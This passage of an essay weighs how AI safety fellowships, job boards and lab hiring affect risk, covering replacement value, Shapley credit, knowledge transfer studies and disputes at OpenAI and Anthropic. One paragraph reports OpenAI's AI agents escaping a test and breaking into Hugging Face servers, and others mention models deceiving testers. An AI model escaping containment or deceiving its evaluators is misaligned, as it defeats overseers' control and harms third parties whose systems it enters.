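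Policy jobs often require a particular citizenship, security clearance, degree or location, which leaves fewer possible replacements. Żurek counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year. At least a few of these fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works and can learn it properly only by working there.

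A ministry will probably fill a vacancy whether or not an AI safety program supplies a candidate, so the important difference may be how much the replacement knows and cares about severe risks from AI. An excellent official with no interest in the subject could be a poor replacement for AI safety purposes. A fellow who knows the subject could still be a poor hire if they can't win over colleagues. The evidence here is thin. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work, and Żurek found almost no public information on what governance organizations need.

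### What employers report

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* is one of the few attempts to ask employers directly about replacement. The research organization surveyed 25 people at a meeting of decision-makers from the effective altruism movement. It asked how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the post unfilled.

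| Average answer | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| First choice over second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice over an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Implied *r*, if *v* is 100 | 67 | 69 |

A few very high answers can pull up an average. The median respondent valued filling a junior post at about five times the advantage of hiring the first choice over the second, and a senior post at four times. Those ratios imply an *r* of 80 for junior posts and 75 for senior posts. With Ines's chances of getting the job, the value added would be between 6 and 10 units, depending on the figures used. In money, however, the average gap between first and second choice is five times as large for a senior post as for a junior one.

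Individual answers differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents found the questions too difficult. The respondents also worked for the movement's own organizations, and labs and governments may value hires differently. Still, the survey helps explain why posts stay empty. The median respondent valued a second-choice junior candidate at $95,000, which Rethink Priorities notes may be about what it costs to make a hire, so an employer that can't get its first choice may be right to leave the post empty.

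The survey also asked how much it would be worth to have someone like a typical hire join the movement. The averages were about $2 million for a junior person and $7.3 million for a senior one, far more than the value of filling any one post. Rethink Priorities infers that recruiting one junior person like this a year could justify a $2 million budget. This is a good argument for valuing a whole career instead of a first job, but each later job will have a runner-up too, and the question didn't explicitly ask respondents to allow for them.

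80,000 Hours (2025) provides evidence from actual hires. Its headhunting service sends employers lists of people who might suit their vacancies. From 2023 to mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements to which a search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. Searches historically took two to five hours each, or roughly 40 to 100 hours per known placement. Automation has since reduced the time per search to as little as five minutes.

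80,000 Hours says that for 15 placements in 2025, the role "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". Its evidence is that the employer wasn't considering the person, who hadn't applied by any other route. This is good evidence that the employer would not otherwise have hired that person, so *p*₀ was low, but it doesn't show that the post would have stayed empty. Suppose a search raised the chance of hiring someone worth 100 units from zero to certainty. The search added 100 units if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, but only 20 if the employer would have hired a runner-up worth 80.

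More recent figures suggest that employers usually have other options. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (De Santis, August 2026) reports that the service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025 and had run 187 searches for 79 organizations in the previous quarter. But about half of the people eventually hired in its searches were never in its database of more than 16,000 candidates, so the employers must have found them another way.

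80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* also describes a survey of 91 organizations that recruit through its job board. The survey identified about 181 new placements, and among the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, the board supplied 20.8% of top candidates. A source of good candidates improves the quality of the runner-up as well as the person hired, so it could be very useful to employers even if each person it placed was easy to replace.

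Evaluators could get much better data by asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied and who else reached the final round, as Thomas-Walters suggested.

### The value of knowing whom to hire

A program may help employers choose between candidates even if it teaches nothing. Employers told MATS Research that the best evidence about a candidate is having worked with them, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. A fellowship gives mentors months to observe someone. Suppose an employer can't tell apart two candidates worth 100 and 60 units and picks one at random, so the expected value of the hire is 80. If a mentor's reference identifies the better candidate, the expected value rises to 100, although neither candidate has learned anything. An apparent selection effect in a study of participants can therefore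 be a real benefit to employers.

The employer also saves time and money. An employee of Epoch AI, a research group, once estimated that it spent about $8,000 on evaluating candidates for each new hire. If a fellowship replaces half of that work, it saves about $4,000. That is small compared with the cost of a stipend, a mentor and several months of computing, so most of the benefit has to come from better hiring choices.

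An employer could get some of the same information with less effort. Some of the organizations MATS interviewed wanted four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Others wanted a longer assessment, because three months often isn't enough to tell who can work independently. A standard form for mentors to rate each fellow might help both groups.

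Relying on recommendations disadvantages people who have none. Most fellowships select for research ability, so they offer little to someone with a background in management or operations. If employers use a fellowship as a shortcut and overlook a better candidate who never took part, the program's signal harms the field, even though it saves the employer time.

### Several claims to one career

Job boards, careers advisers, employers and fellowships can all claim credit for the same career. 80,000 Hours counts places at MATS and the Horizon Fellowship, a policy program, as job board placements. If someone placed this way later gets a safety job, MATS or Horizon can count them again. Probably Good, a careers adviser, reports helping more than 85 people into impactful careers since late 2024, some of whom may also appear in other organizations' figures.

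Suppose a course, a fellowship and an employer were each necessary for a career worth 90 units. Each then had a counterfactual impact of 90, and adding these gives 270. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that the separate figures are correct but that adding them is a mistake. The group's impact is the value that would have been lost if none of them had acted, which is 90.

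The same mistake makes careers look cheaper than they are. If the course spent $5,000 on this person, the fellowship $50,000 and the employer $45,000, each can report producing a career for only the amount it spent. A donor who funded all three might think their $100,000 had produced three careers, when it had produced one.

Impact Academy, which trains people for careers that help others, tries to claim only part of the change it observes. Staff score each fellow's expected career contribution before and after the program, and then judge how much of the change was due to it, partly by asking the fellow. In its example, an imaginary fellow called Alice goes from 2 to 10, and the program was responsible for 10% of the change:

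(10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8

Claiming 0.8 points is much more cautious than claiming all 10, or the whole increase of 8. But the figure depends heavily on the 10%, which can mean two things. If it is the chance that Alice would not have changed without the program, 0.8 is an estimate of counterfactual impact, and other organizations may also have had an impact on the same career. If it is a share of the credit, all the shares should add up to 100%, but they may not when each organization chooses its own. For example, a course might claim 50% and an employer 60%. The method also leaves out replacement, unless staff already allowed for it when they scored Alice's career.

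The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides credit so that the shares always add up to the total. If contributors arrive one at a time, each one's share is the average amount it adds to what is already there, taken over every possible order of arrival. If the course, fellowship and employer are all necessary, the career happens only when the last of them arrives. Each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 30 units.

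Now suppose that either the course or the fellowship alone would have been enough to prepare the person for the job. The employer completes the career in the four of the six possible orders where it doesn't come first, so it gets 60. The course completes it only when the employer comes first and the course second, which is one order of the six, so it gets 15. The fellowship also gets 15, by the same reasoning.

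| | Course | Fellowship | Employer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three necessary: counterfactual impact | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |
| All three necessary: Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Course or fellowship enough: counterfactual impact | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Course or fellowship enough: Shapley value | 15 | 15 | 60 | 90 |

If the eight-point change in Alice's score had also required three organizations, Impact Academy would receive 2.67 points under the Shapley value, compared with the 0.8 it receives under its own method.

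*Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of an organization with a job worth 100 units and three equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. No applicant has any counterfactual impact, because another would take the job. The Shapley value gives 75 units to the organization and 8.33 to each applicant. With more applicants, the organization's share rises further. So when qualified people are plentiful, most of the credit goes to whoever created the job, and a program that supplies one more applicant gets very little.

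*Shapley values* argues that using Shapley values would help people coordinate. Two donors with $1,000 each could jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. A donor who looks only at counterfactual impact would prefer the joint project, because it needs both donors and each would count all 15 units, even though the separate projects are worth 20 in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors using Shapley values would both choose the separate projects.

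But using the Shapley value can lead to bad decisions once others have committed. If the course is over, the employer is waiting, and only the fellowship is missing, paying for the fellowship produces all 90 units. A donor who counted only its share of 30 might refuse. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* makes this objection with a $2 contribution that would complete a project worth $1 billion. If the donor's share of the credit is a billionth, the contribution seems to be worth only $1.

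The shares also depend on who is counted. The person who had the career was surely necessary too, and adding them to the first example reduces everyone else's share from 30 to 22.5, although nothing about the career has changed.

*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) accepts the Shapley value as a sound way to divide credit in principle, but argues that charity evaluators never have enough information to use it. To divide credit among three organizations, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened with each of the eight possible combinations, from none to all three, and for ten organizations there are 1,024.

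## How do people who move change the organization that hires them?

Dividing the credit for a person's career makes sense only if they changed something where they worked. A new employee can bring skills the employer lacked, including unwritten know-how. They can also bring a research agenda, meaning a set of questions and a way of tackling them. Finally, they can connect the employer with colleagues elsewhere, influence whom it hires next, or win arguments about what it should do.

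Economists and management researchers have studied some of these routes for decades, mostly among engineers and scientists who file patents. There seems to be no equivalent research on people in AI safety, so the measurements come from other fields.

The fact that someone was hired does not show that knowledge moved with them. Zolas, Goldschlag and colleagues (2015), in *Wrapping it up in a person*, linked payroll records from research grants at eight Midwestern universities to US census data. They followed 3,197 people who had worked on the grants and received doctorates between 2009 and 2011. A year after leaving, 57.1% worked in academia, 38.7% in industry and 4.1% in government. More than half of those in industry had joined firms that do no research and development. The graduates tended to work at places that paid well, which Zolas and colleagues consider consistent with knowledge reaching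 productive businesses. But the pattern could also arise because such businesses attract the best graduates, and the data don't show whether any employer changed what it did.

### Following ideas through patents

To find out whether an employer uses what a recruit knows, researchers need a record of which ideas it uses. For inventions, they can use patents, which name the inventor and owner and cite related earlier inventions. If someone files a patent at one firm and later another at a second, they have probably changed jobs. If the second firm then cites their old patents more often than before, it is probably making more use of their ideas.

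Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, applied this method to 3,976 patents from 1981 to 1990 whose inventors later changed firms. They paired each with a patent from the same year and field whose inventor had not moved, and compared how often the hiring firm cited the two before and after the move. They estimate that hiring an inventor increased the firm's use of that person's earlier ideas by about 202%. In absolute terms the increase was small, from about 14 citations a year per thousand patents to 40.

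The hiring firms cited their future recruits' patents more often than the paired patents even before the move. Counting citations only after the move would have made this existing interest look like an effect of the hire. AI labs presumably also hire people whose work they already like, so if a lab uses a researcher's method after hiring them, the hire may not be the reason.

Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own old patents, and only a third came from people at the firm other than the recruits and their collaborators. Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruits' role to shrink as colleagues learned from them, but it persisted. If safety research works the same way, a lab that loses a researcher may lose much of what it gained by hiring them.

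### Skills and unwritten know-how

Papers and manuals leave out much of what makes a method work, such as which settings to try first or how to recognize a failed experiment. *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) describes how Samsung acquired this kind of knowledge after entering the memory chip business in 1983. Samsung licensed designs from Micron, an American firm that was reluctant to share know-how Samsung could use to develop its own chips. It also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired experienced engineers from companies such as IBM and Intel. Ten months after developing its first chip from Micron's technology, the laboratory had its own design for the next generation, reportedly better than the one Micron had licensed.

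Samsung was also spending heavily on research and getting help from equipment makers, so it is hard to tell how much the engineers contributed. Song and colleagues looked for wider evidence in the patents of 28 engineers who moved from the United States to Korea or Taiwan. The patents these engineers cited after moving were more likely to belong to their former employers than similar patents they did not cite. This suggests that the engineers kept using what they knew, but not that their new colleagues learned it.

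*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. The new firm was more likely to gain knowledge from the hire if it depended less on its own past work, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already had, or if the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. A frontier lab's core technology is training large models, so by analogy, a safety researcher may find it easier to introduce a new test for deceptive behavior than to change how the lab trains its main model.

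Colleagues also have to value what the recruit brings. *Experience Matters* (Kaiser, Kongsted and colleagues, 2018) examines 5,385 Danish firms between 1999 and 2004. Hiring people with experience of university research raised a firm's patent output more than hiring other researchers did, but firms needed a research-friendly culture to benefit much. Kaiser and colleagues measured that culture by whether top management included a scientist, which is a rough proxy. A safety researcher may likewise have less influence if their manager has no interest in safety.

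Some evidence also comes from AI companies. Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, traced about 22,000 former students and postdocs of roughly 2,000 leading AI scientists. In their preliminary results, firms that hired these people became 8–13% more productive, meaning they produced more from the same labor and capital. However, well-run firms may be better at attracting such people, and a more productive company isn't necessarily safer.

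### A research agenda

Someone who brings a new agenda to an organization usually needs a senior post to get the staff, computing and time to pursue it. At Samsung in 1989, 14 of the 36 people leading development teams had worked overseas, and Song and colleagues report that engineers like these steered the company's technology strategy. Someone who has just finished a twelve-week fellowship is unlikely to get that much control.

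Jain (2024), in *The diffusion of recruit knowledge and core technological change in organizations*, used more than 140,000 patents to study hiring at over 4,450 American biotechnology firms between 1970 and 2017. Existing staff tended to resist technological change, but hires with long research experience made a change in the firm's core technology more likely, particularly if they worked on projects with existing staff. Jain advises against hiring scientists only because their knowledge is unfamiliar to the firm, since this may make such a change less likely.

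Jain tested whether the firm's main technology changed, while *Learning-by-Hiring*, which found that unfamiliar expertise helped, tested whether a firm used the recruit's knowledge at all. The two results are compatible if a specialist can get unfamiliar methods used in a new area but needs experience and allies to change the main technology. If AI labs are similar, one respected senior researcher could do more to change how a lab trains its models than several junior ones.

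Recruits whom an employer already knows well may bring less new knowledge. ESMT Berlin's *In hiring, the less you know, the more you'll grow* describes a study of scientists who changed firms. Those with more existing ties to people at the new firm drew less on knowledge that only they had, and their inventions tended to have less impact. Lab-run fellowships may have the same drawback, because a lab that hires its own former fellows gets people it has tested but may already have learned much of what they know.

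### Colleagues elsewhere

A research group that loses someone to a lab can also learn from the move. *Gone but not forgotten* (Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale, 2006) used patent citations to show that about 50% more knowledge flowed to an inventor's former location than if the inventor had never lived there. The paper attributes much of the extra flow to personal relationships that people form at a shared institution and keep after they leave.

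The effect was nearly twice as large between fields as within a field. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that having worked in the same place can substitute for belonging to the same professional community. For example, two interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, would probably read each other's papers anyway, but an interpretability researcher and a policy analyst might know of each other's work only because they once shared an office.

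Companies that lose staff benefit in a similar way. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot* (Rosenkopf and Corredoira, 2010) found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite patents from the firms those employees joined.

Even junior employees can keep in touch with old colleagues if their employer allows it. Within the limits of a confidentiality agreement, someone at a lab can tell a nonprofit which safety problems come up in practice and tell the lab which outside research deserves attention. These relationships can also spread techniques for making models more capable, which may be harmful.

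### Whom the employer hires next

When Samsung entered the chip business, it first recruited Im-Sung Lee, who had worked for GE, IBM and Sharp, as a technical adviser. Lee may have contributed most by helping Samsung recruit four other experienced Korean engineers from the United States. Song and colleagues report that these engineers played important roles in planning how Samsung would acquire technology.

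A recruit can lead to further hires without being in charge of hiring, because employers in AI safety rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust. This requires that the employer has money for more posts and the recruit knows good candidates. Even without recommendations, one hire can make the next easier. Baviskar and colleagues propose that firms known for employing elite AI researchers attract more of them, and that this advantage often continues after the original employees leave.

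People recruited through an earlier hire add to that person's effect only if they are better for safety than those the employer would otherwise have hired. If they all come from the same small circle, the employer may also hear fewer points of view.

### Arguing inside

Employees can also try to change particular decisions, such as by persuading managers to delay a release or run another test. They need access to the people who make the decision, and either formal authority or enough credibility to influence them without it. Jain's results on staff who resist change are the closest measured evidence, but those results concern which technologies a firm develops, not which risks it accepts.

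People who are hard to replace may have more influence on the organization that hires them. Singh and Agrawal point out that an employee gains bargaining power when the firm depends on them for important knowledge. They were discussing who captures the financial benefit, but managers also have a reason to listen to the objections of someone they need to keep. A junior researcher whom many qualified applicants could replace has much less of this power.

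Outsiders probably hear about more of employees' failures to change a lab than their successes. If an employee talks a lab out of a bad plan, the lab may never mention it, but an employee who loses the argument may resign in public.

### Why the trail fades at AI companies

Patent citations are an imperfect measure of knowledge even in industries that patent heavily. Firms cite some patents to avoid lawsuits, and patent examiners add many citations. Inventors who stop filing patents after a move drop out of the data, even if they teach their new colleagues what they know.

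The measure is almost useless for confidential safety work. A decision to delay a release is not an invention, and publishing the details of a safeguard could help attackers get around it. A lab could build an internal test on a recruit's earlier research without citing it publicly, so a lack of citations is no evidence that the recruit had no influence. A citation to the recruit's paper shows only that someone at the lab thought it relevant.

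Counting research papers instead doesn't solve the problem, because AI researchers publish less once they join a company. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) combines publication records with US employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Compared with researchers who moved between universities, those who left universities for industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents three years later. The increase in patents looks so large partly because few of these researchers had patented before. Their chance of obtaining a patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

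*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a similar decline in a dataset of 150,000 computer scientists. Five years after joining Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM, researchers published about 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track university jobs. Their AI papers fell by 46% and their other papers by 65%.

Studies disagree about whether researchers' best work suffers when they move to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies produced more highly cited AI papers than before, but fewer in other areas of computer science. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, report that AI researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after the move. An evaluator who tracks alumni through their papers will see less of their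 work after they join a company, whatever they achieve there.

An evaluator can look for other traces inside a lab, but each of them could have a different cause.

| Route | Possible trace | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and know-how | A test the team could not run before, with the recruit's name in the code | The lab acquired better tools at the same time |
| Research agenda | A new team or series of papers led by the recruit | The lab had already chosen the topic and hired someone to pursue it |
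| Outside colleagues | Joint papers, mentoring, or an invitation for outsiders to test a model | The two organizations already worked together |
| Later hiring | Referrals, and more staff from the recruit's old program | The lab likes that program's graduates anyway |
| Arguing inside | A memo, followed by a different decision | Several people made the same argument, or a regulator was about to step in |

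Outsiders can see new teams, joint papers and mentoring. Code histories, referrals and memos usually stay inside the company.

### From a MATS project to Anthropic

Papers become weaker evidence after a researcher moves, but they can help the researcher get hired in the first place. ICLR, a leading AI conference, publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Miserocchi and colleagues used these scores to compare about 18,000 first-time authors, giving more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones. They estimate that acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six large companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. If smaller labs hire the same way, a fellowship that helps someone publish a paper also improves their job prospects.

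Nina Panickssery's career followed this sequence. She took part in MATS in the summer of 2023, with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as her mentor, and the project led to the paper *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which describes a way to change a language model's behavior without retraining it. Researchers show the model pairs of examples, one with a behavior, such as flattering the user, and one without it. They then calculate the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. Adding this difference while the model writes makes the behavior more common, and subtracting it makes the behavior less common.

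The paper won an award at ACL 2024, a major conference on language technology. After the program, Panickssery joined Anthropic as a research scientist, and she has since mentored several groups of participants at MATS and SPAR. In a testimonial for MATS, she calls the program a great way to learn quickly and meet collaborators, but doesn't discuss whether she would have joined Anthropic without it.

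MATS gives no evidence that Anthropic changed its methods because it hired her. If Anthropic now uses this kind of steering, it could have learned the method from the paper, as any lab could, or from Hubinger, who already worked there. It could also have developed something similar itself.

Hubinger's involvement also makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. Panickssery may have brought Anthropic a new line of research, or she may have learned one that her mentor already favored. Another participant he mentored, Johannes Treutlein, has also worked at Anthropic since 2024, on stress-testing alignment. Hubinger may have recommended one or both of them, but MATS doesn't say whether he did.

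Since Panickssery joined Anthropic, her best-documented influence has been through mentoring people outside the company. This mentoring could be very valuable because experienced supervisors are scarce in AI safety, and it gives her a chance to spot people Anthropic might hire. But she could also have mentored from a university or a nonprofit, and there is no public list of where her mentees went. To find out whether she changed Anthropic itself, someone would have to ask her colleagues what they were planning before she arrived.

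## Does staffing frontier labs with safety researchers reduce risk?

Outsiders can't tell whether Panickssery changed how Anthropic builds its models, and the same is true of most safety researchers at frontier labs. People therefore argue about these jobs mainly from general principles and from the few disputes that become public. Much of the disagreement is about whether safety staff can change a lab's decisions when the change would cost the lab money. Critics also think that employing safety staff benefits a lab, for example by improving its products and reputation, and that these benefits may increase the risk from AI more than the staff's work reduces it.

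### What a lab offers

A safety researcher at a lab can study a model while the company is still training it. Outsiders usually have to wait for the finished product, and may see only its outputs, not its internal activity. If someone at the lab finds that a model deceives its testers, colleagues can retrain it before release. An outside group that finds the same flaw later has to persuade the company to fix a product it is already selling.

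In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic, whose technology he thinks could destroy humanity. He had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), eventually leading a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. At Anthropic he would help design the model spec, which sets out the character and behavior the company wants Claude to have.

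Carlsmith himself raised an objection to this plan. Most of the danger from AI with the wrong goals may come from models that disobey their spec, and better wording would do little about those. A rule against taking over the world is easy to write, but it is hard to build a model that reliably follows it. He gave this argument some weight, but replied that a model could also cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what its spec said. He also expected the content of a spec to affect how well a company can get a model to obey it. A spec could also help with other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

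He also wanted to learn. He had written about AI development from a distance for years, and his plan for keeping very capable AI under control was still abstract. At Anthropic he could find out what the plan was missing and work with people who might carry it out. He expected to learn a great deal, which would also benefit his next employer if he later left.

Employees can also argue for safety in decisions that only the lab can make. Carlsmith's examples include setting good standards for testing, publishing evidence of alarming behavior in models, supporting regulation and "freaking out at the right time". But he is wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing such things when they would cripple its business. This matters because the decisions that would reduce risk most, such as abandoning a powerful model, are often the most expensive. He thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out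 of the race to build advanced AI, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Adding safety-minded staff may not make a lab stop sooner. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he would want to pause if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on. Karnofsky was speaking for himself.

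### When the lab does harm overall

A good employee usually strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so if a lab makes the world more dangerous, a talented recruit could add to the danger. Carlsmith rejects this as a general reason to stay away. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like. Even if it were harmful, he argues, one person's work there could still do more good than harm. He gives Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, as examples.

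One of his reasons is that he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He points out that this comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some of them might be running safety teams at other labs or nonprofits.

Other people think safety researchers should focus on persuading governments to slow or halt AI development, and that they can do this best from outside the companies they want to restrain. Carlsmith supports such restraint but rejects the conclusion, because a pause mainly gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that research. A lab can also strengthen the case for restraint by sharing evidence of danger.

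One reader objected that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of working against the labs, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat seeking an international treaty. The objection is reasonable in his case, since he writes well and already had an audience, but it applies less to someone whose main skill is running experiments on large models.

Safety research can also make a product more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behavior, partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used this method to build ChatGPT, which greatly sped up commercial competition. If a new safeguard halves the chance that each use of a model causes serious harm, but the lab then allows three times as much use, the expected harm rises by half. The safeguard reduces expected harm only if use less than doubles.

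The best reply is that the lab might have expanded use anyway, in which case the safeguard halves the harm. The answer probably depends on the kind of research. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, so work on obedience may increase sales. A test that reveals hidden goals is more likely to give the company a reason to wait. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too careful to avoid accidentally speeding up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides.

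### Reputation, pay and freedom to speak

A lab that employs respected safety researchers looks more careful, whether or not anyone there listens to them. Carlsmith accepts that some people will read his move to Anthropic as a stronger endorsement than he intends. He tried to limit this by writing in an essay that the technology these labs are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for preventing it. But most people who hear about the move won't read the essay.

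His move does convey some accurate information, because he says he would be less comfortable working for some of Anthropic's competitors. If safety researchers choose employers this way, labs that want to hire them have a reason to behave well. That only works if researchers are willing to turn down or leave a lab that doesn't.

Pay creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic gives staff equity, so an employee who persuades the company to hold back a profitable model may lose money. Carlsmith acknowledged this risk in his essay, and a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. He replied that he would accept it for now and might give it up later, depending on what he learned about his role and influence. He hoped to donate some of the money, but also valued what it could do for his freedom and family.

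Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said that equity had almost no effect on their judgment, and thought they were more biased by their social circle, their secure and prestigious job, and their wish not to hurt people's feelings. A critic answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both may be right, in which case giving up equity would remove only part of the bias.

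Staff equity can also pay for safety work elsewhere. Another commenter, who had helped colleagues plan their donations, said Anthropic matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their equity. This could become a major source of money for outside groups, but it would also give them a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which might make them slower to criticize it.

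Working at a lab can change people's views even apart from the pay, since most people absorb opinions from their colleagues. Carlsmith accepts this risk too. He had already published his main views on AI, which makes it easier to see how they change, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic. But he would not promise never to move toward his colleagues' opinions, because they might be right. When a researcher's views shift this way, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the researcher learned something or just absorbed the opinions of colleagues.

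Carlsmith agreed on terms with Anthropic in advance to protect his freedom to write. He needs approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but he can write about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If this arrangement failed, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. Few people straight out of a fellowship could negotiate terms like these. Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticizing a company. Carlsmith thinks this was bad, and notes that Anthropic has dropped the practice and no longer enforces the old agreements.

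### Drift into capability work

People who join a lab to work on safety may end up making its models more capable. Many of the skills are the same, and an internal transfer is easier than finding a new employer. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, helped develop the 2017 training method. He also worked on OpenAI's early GPT models, and Carlsmith gives that work as an example of how Anthropic's researchers have accelerated capabilities.

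There is no good estimate of how often safety researchers at labs move into capabilities work. The few program alumni known to work on capabilities may have moved from a safety team or gone straight into those jobs. To tell which, an evaluator would need each person's job history within the lab, not just their current title. Researchers can also drift toward capabilities work without changing jobs, if their safety team gradually spends more time making the product reliable.

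One defense of taking a capabilities job is that the lab would have hired another engineer anyway, perhaps one who cared less about safety. An engineer who is worried about the technology can refuse particular projects or warn the public, but until they do, they are helping to build it. If they are better at the job than the other engineer would have been, they also speed up its development.

### The groups that lose their leaders

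Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and that his move there added to this concentration. Such concentration can lead to groupthink and make people reluctant to criticize the company. It also takes researchers away from nonprofits and governments that might need them more. He sees some benefit in having many colleagues with similar concerns, but he mostly accepts the drawbacks because he thinks Anthropic is a notably better place for him to work on a model spec.

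Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK AISI, argued in 2026 that a unique leadership post outside the labs may matter more than one more senior post at a lab. This can happen when the person is harder to replace in the outside post than at the lab. Suppose a lab would get 10 more units of value from hiring an institute's research director than from hiring its next choice. The director's work at the institute is worth 100 units, and the best available successor's would be worth 60. If the director moves, the lab gains 10 units and the institute loses 40. Part of that loss is offset if the lab's next choice stays in a useful job elsewhere.

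How good the successor would be matters more than whether the post is unique. The institute loses nothing when someone leaves if a deputy would do the job just as well. Some lab posts are also nearly unique, because only a few people help write the spec for a leading model. Carlsmith could therefore accept Irving's argument and still go to Anthropic.

Outside groups also lose senior staff to one another. By the time Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson had gone to Forethought and Lukas Finnveden to Redwood Research, both nonprofits. Labs also sometimes train people who later lead outside institutions, as the careers of Irving and Jade Leung show, so the loss to outside groups is not always permanent.

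### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. At least two had come from organizations that test AI from outside the labs. In 2025, Korbak worked at the UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research.

The dispute concerned how staff may share information with outside safety organizations. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he was given no further details.

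Balesni was working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

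OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a breach of trust. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that the company's first statement accused them of breaking its rules on accessing such information. OpenAI did not say what they had shared.

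The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. A lab has good reasons to control information that could help an attacker, and safety researchers can break reasonable rules. But if "talking to METR" was Korbak's job, he and his managers must have disagreed about how he should do it, and only his managers could end the disagreement by firing him.

Either way, the case shows a weakness in the argument for working inside labs. People hired from outside groups are useful partly because they stay in touch with former colleagues, but an employer can restrict or punish that contact. If the letter is right, the dismissals will also lead some of the remaining staff to raise fewer concerns.

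### Leaving with a warning

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, worked on pretraining, the largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the two companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such dangerous technology. He said he was leaving the industry.

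His post announcing the decision had more than 115 million views within about a day. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. This made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he warned that the pressure to stay ahead might lead it to do so.

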